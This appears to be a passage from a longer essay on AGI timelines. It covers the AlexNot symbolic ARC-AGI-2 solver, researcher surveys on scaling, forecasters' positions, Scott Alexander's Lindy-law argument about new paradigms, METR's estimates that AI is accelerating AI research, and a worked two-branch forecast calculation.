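Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system that uses no neural networks. They built it to find out how well explicit rules can do on ARC-AGI-2. It treats each puzzle as a search for a short program.

AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, because a program that is both short and accurate has probably captured the rule. If the output is always the input in mirror image, for example, an instruction to flip the grid takes only a few symbols, while listing a 10-by-10 output cell by cell takes 100 colour codes. AlexNot starts with a collection of candidate programs, changes them at random, keeps those that compress the examples best, and repeats. Hand-written detectors for patterns such as objects and symmetry steer the search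 toward promising changes. The search ends with several weighted candidates instead of a single answer, and a person can read them all.

AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, or 13.33 percent. With so few puzzles, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 19 percent. Each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, so the whole set cost less than half a cent. Case and Danger say AlexNot performed on a par with the top three entries in the 2025 competition at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. Its score is close to the third-place entry's, but the competition tested entries on hidden puzzles that their makers had never seen.

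They also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the pair scored 31.53 percent on the competition's leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 27.64 percent on the 2025 leaderboard. If the two figures are comparable, AlexNot added about 4 points, or five puzzles in 120. The gain is small and comes from a small test, but it required almost no extra resources and suggests that the two systems fail on partly different puzzles.

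GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, so AlexNot is far from replacing a language model. Case and Danger don't want it to, and say the field should not return to purely symbolic AI. A version of AlexNot also recovers known equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business, which suggests it could serve as a tool that needs little compute and whose reasoning people can inspect. A language model that writes programs might build such a tool when it needs one. Claude helped Case and Danger with AlexNot's code, and they sketch ways for language models to turn themselves into hybrids of neural networks and rules.

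## What the need for a new method would mean for forecasts

None of the alternatives has yet replaced the transformer. If language models also fall short of AGI, AGI will require a method that nobody has found. How soon AGI could arrive would then depend on how long the discovery takes. Many sceptics conclude that it must be far off, but the need for a new method does not show that finding one will take long.

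### What researchers said about scaling

Sceptics most often quote a figure from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The society asked whether "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI, and 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to Futurism's *Tip the Scales*. Of the 475 people surveyed, about 67 percent worked in academia and 19 percent in companies, and about a fifth were students.

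Fewer than 475 people may have answered that question, because respondents could choose which themes to cover. Only 36 percent answered the questions for another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the share was similar for the AGI chapter, the 76 percent figure is based on about 170 people's answers.

A bigger problem is that respondents may have understood "current approaches" differently. TechSpot paraphrased the question as asking about adding more computing power and data to current models, which is close to scaling alone. But by early 2025, the current approach already included reinforcement learning and tools. A researcher who expects AGI to come from pretraining, reinforcement learning and a good harness, all on a much larger scale, would answer "unlikely" to TechSpot's version and "likely" to the broader one. nostalgebraist could also have answered "unlikely" in 2020 while thinking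 that better querying might be all that transformers lacked. The 76 percent therefore probably includes people who don't think AGI needs an undiscovered method.

The survey's result on symbolic methods is similarly ambiguous. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60 percent of respondents saw a role for symbolic methods in any system approaching human-like reasoning. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own symbolic programs while playing ARC-AGI-3, so a respondent could see such a role and still expect AGI to come from a language model. The answers also predate Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

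A newer Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey asked 350 experts who would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Forty-six percent expected only a few actors to be able to, and 54 percent expected the ability to spread to dozens. CFR guesses that the first group expects scaling laws to hold, which would keep development expensive, and that the second expects new methods. But frontier AI could also spread without a new method, if chips get cheaper or companies publish their models' weights.

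### Who has said what, and when

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, brought his forecasts forward considerably in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), he moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August he gave a 50 percent chance that a harder milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", would arrive before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.

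Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is a little more cautious, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who considers AI's lack of on-the-job learning a major obstacle, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

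Yann LeCun told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that AI would not reach human level "by just scaling up LLMs", Digital Journal reported. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Ilya Sutskever, who told a conference in 2024 that "Pre-training as we know it will end", because the data is not growing and "we have but one internet".

Few of these people have named a result that would prove them wrong. The last column below is inferred from their positions, except for Mowshowitz, who comes close to stating his own test.

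| Person and date | Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 | None by the end of 2027, with no deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Somewhat less than an even chance of one in 2027 | Nothing close to one by the end of 2028, with no slowdown |
| LeCun, early 2025 | Scaling up language models will not be enough for human-level AI | A language model that reaches human level after enlargement alone |
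| Sutskever, 2025 | Pretraining "was the thing to scale" | Larger pretraining runs again produce most of the progress |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Training on many tasks makes models generalize beyond them | Models keep improving on tasks with a grader and stall on the rest |

By early 2025, Amodei had also said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". He said only that this was possible, so strictly, no outcome in 2026 could refute it.

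LeCun and Kokotajlo could both be right, because a superhuman AI researcher built with reinforcement learning, tools and perhaps a new kind of memory would fulfill Kokotajlo's forecast without contradicting what LeCun told AFP. People who agree that scaling alone is insufficient can still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive.

### Alexander's argument

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) is the clearest attack on the inference from "AGI needs a new method" to "AGI is far off". Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, thinks the inference fails even if its premise is true. His argument runs as follows:

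1. A new method would not have to start from nothing. The human brain is a neural network, so AGI will very likely use one too, and probably deep learning. Sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually place the wrong turn at language models and transformers.
2. The time since the last big advance gives a rough estimate of the wait for another of the same size. Transformers appeared nine years ago, so the estimate is nine more years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, which gives 16.
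3. Such estimates are spread out widely. There is a 25 percent chance of an advance like the transformer within three years, and of one like deep learning within five.
4. Later discoveries may be harder to make, but more people are looking for them, and AI will increasingly help.
5. A new method would be in full use soon after its invention. The five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up, and the leading companies now have the computers.
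6. Companies have little reason to risk a new method while the old one still turns scale into results. If it stops, they will spend a few months trying out proposals that already exist, and scaling will then continue from where it left off.

He concludes that extrapolating from current language models is the best way to forecast AI progress, even if language models never become AGI.

The second and third premises use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. If T is the time since the last advance, one common form of the rule is

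P(the wait is longer than t) = T / (T + t).

The wait is then equally likely to be shorter or longer than T, and it has a 25 percent chance of being shorter than T/3. Alexander's figures for T/3 are three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning.

The formula also gives a 25 percent chance that the wait is longer than 3T, which is 27 years for an advance like the transformer and 48 for one like deep learning. The chance of another advance as large as the transformer by the end of 2030 is 4/13, or about 31 percent. Alexander's rule is enough to counter the claim that the need for a new method makes AGI too remote to worry about, but it is compatible with the view that AGI will probably not arrive this decade. Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule predicts, but he bases that on the fourth premise, not on the rule.

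### Can past discoveries date an unknown one?

Lindy's law estimates the wait for a new method only from how long the current one has lasted, and the estimate depends heavily on which method one picks. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes multi-layer perceptrons in 1967, which give a median wait of 59 years, and chain of thought in 2024, which gives two. The gaps between landmarks on the list since 1967 were 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. The shrinking gaps could mean that advances are steadily speeding up, or that people remember more of the small advances from recent years.

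AGI may also need several discoveries. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It says that language models have made no progress on any of them. That is hard to reconcile with models' improved consistency on easy questions, or with Astra's skill at unfamiliar games. Still, the number of missing discoveries greatly affects the forecast. If two are necessary and each independently follows Alexander's nine-year rule, the median wait for both is 22 years. For six, it is 73 years. Those figures are too high if one discovery solves several problems at once, as often happens in machine learning. For example, a model that learned lastingly from its own mistakes would probably also become more reliable.

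The same essay makes a more basic objection, that AGI will take as long as these problems take to solve, and that progress in basic science is hard to predict. If so, Alexander's figures of three and nine years have little support. But the objection undermines the sceptic's forecast just as much, because someone who cannot tell when a discovery will come has no grounds for saying it will come late.

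Recent history supports the sixth premise better than the rule of thumb supports the second. In 2020 nostalgebraist said that people needed a more effective way to query transformers. Alexander lists fine-tuning on human preferences under 2022 and chain of thought under 2024. Nostalgebraist was right that something was missing, and much of it arrived within four years. The timing also fits Alexander's account of how companies switch. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, OpenAI's Orion model reached GPT-4's performance after 20 percent of its training, and the other 80 percent brought diminishing returns. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5, while longer reasoning before each answer gave companies another way to use computing power.

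These methods were easy to adopt because they could be added to an existing pretrained model. A hybrid with memory layers that need less computation would also fit into the usual training process. But if the missing method requires a different kind of network trained from the beginning, it is too optimistic to expect progress to resume "from wherever it left off". Pathway's puzzle solver and LeCun's small world models can now do a much narrower range of tasks than language models, and a company that switched to either would first have to rebuild the abilities its existing models had. More computers would help with that, but they would not guarantee that the new design scales.

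### Does faster AI research shorten the wait?

Alexander's fourth premise is that AI will help with the search. The best evidence on how much it already helps comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

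METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Using a combined index of benchmark scores, METR estimated 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

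Outsiders cannot check the main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Forecasters still took it seriously. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times, which is about what results from crediting AI with 80 percent of a doubling (2^0.8 = 1.74). Three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

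Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' work. Suppose that half of past progress came from growth in training computation and half from better methods. If computation keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, tripling the output requires 3², or nine times as much work. Cotra estimates that the required increase was four to nine times at the start and is perhaps ten by now, because the easiest improvements are found first. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

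Those better methods are mostly ways to get more out of each unit of computation. It is much less clear whether the same speed-up applies to finding a replacement for language models. METR measured benchmark scores on well-specified tasks and calls the link to broader ability uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic had seen "signs of life".

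METR's smaller experiments show the same pattern. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. With Claude Fable 5, they achieved in about 4.4 hours what took eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. People can tell immediately whether a change has helped by timing the script, but judgment is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *TASTE*, models were barely better than guessing at choosing between research proposals.

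AI with poor judgment could still speed up discovery, because people can supply the judgment. The transformer's inventors were working on translation, which can be scored automatically, so faster experiments would have let them try more designs. But the time people spend on judgment soon limits the speedup. If choosing what to try takes a fifth of a researcher's time and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the whole job gets about 3.6 times faster (1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10)). Even if everything else took no time, the job would be only five times faster.

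ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tried to put a number on slow judgment. His model, which is based on the one by Lifland and colleagues, splits research judgment in two. One part is knowing which small experiments will also work at large scale, and AI can practise this because results come back quickly. The other is knowing whether a gain on the chosen measure has any real value. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model predicts AI that beats top experts at virtually everything by June 2027. If it improves at the second only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. The 20-month delay depends on invented rates of improvement, but it shows how rapid progress elsewhere can offset quite a severe weakness in judgment.

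How much AI can help researchers find a new method depends on which ability language models lack. If they lack only a good way to keep learning after release, they may be able to help find one, since experiments can show whether a model still remembers what it learned a week earlier. But if they can't recognize a promising new idea, they are least useful for making the discovery that AGI requires.

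### A forecast with two branches

The calculation below shows how much the need for a new method would change a forecast date. All of its inputs are invented. "Current methods" means pretraining, reinforcement learning and a harness, all of which can still grow.

Let p be the chance that current methods suffice. If they do, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. If they don't, it arrives d years later than it otherwise would have. The chance of AGI within t years is then

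p × t/10 + (1 − p) × (t − d)/10,

where each fraction stays between 0 and 1. The median is the t at which this reaches one half. With p at 60 percent and a delay of 3 years, the sum is (t − 1.2)/10, so the median is 6.2 years. The table uses delays of 3, 9 and 27 years, the quarter, half and three-quarter points of Alexander's rule for an advance like the transformer.

| Chance that current methods suffice | Median with a 3-year delay | 9-year delay | 27-year delay |
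|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.6 years | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 6.2 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 10.7 | 28.7 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 12.8 | 30.8 |

For someone who gives current methods a 60 percent chance of sufficing and expects a 9-year delay if they don't, the median depends most on how long current methods would need. Spreading that 60 percent over 20 years instead of ten moves the median from 8.3 years to 13.6, and spreading it over five moves it to 4.2. Tripling the delay to 27 years leaves the median at 8.3, because the chance of success with current methods alone reaches 50 percent before even the 9-year delay ends.

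If the chance that scaling alone is enough is below 50 percent, the median depends heavily on the length of the delay. At 40 percent, raising the delay from 3 years to 27 moves the median from 6.8 years to 28.7. Two people who put the chance at 60 and 40 percent but agree on everything else can therefore differ by 20 years in their median if they expect a long delay, and by about seven months if they expect a short one.

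A median also doesn't show how likely AGI is to arrive much earlier or later. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance that no new method is needed, and expects a 27-year delay if one is, has a median forecast of almost 31 years but a 10 percent chance of AGI within five. Someone who puts that chance at 60 percent and expects the same delay has a median of 8.3 years but a 40 percent chance of waiting at least 27.

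If AI made the search for a new method twice as fast, a 27-year delay would shrink to 13.5 years, and the median for someone at 40 percent would fall from 28.7 years to 15.2. METR's factor of two can't simply be used as an estimate of that speed-up, because it describes progress with methods that Anthropic already has.
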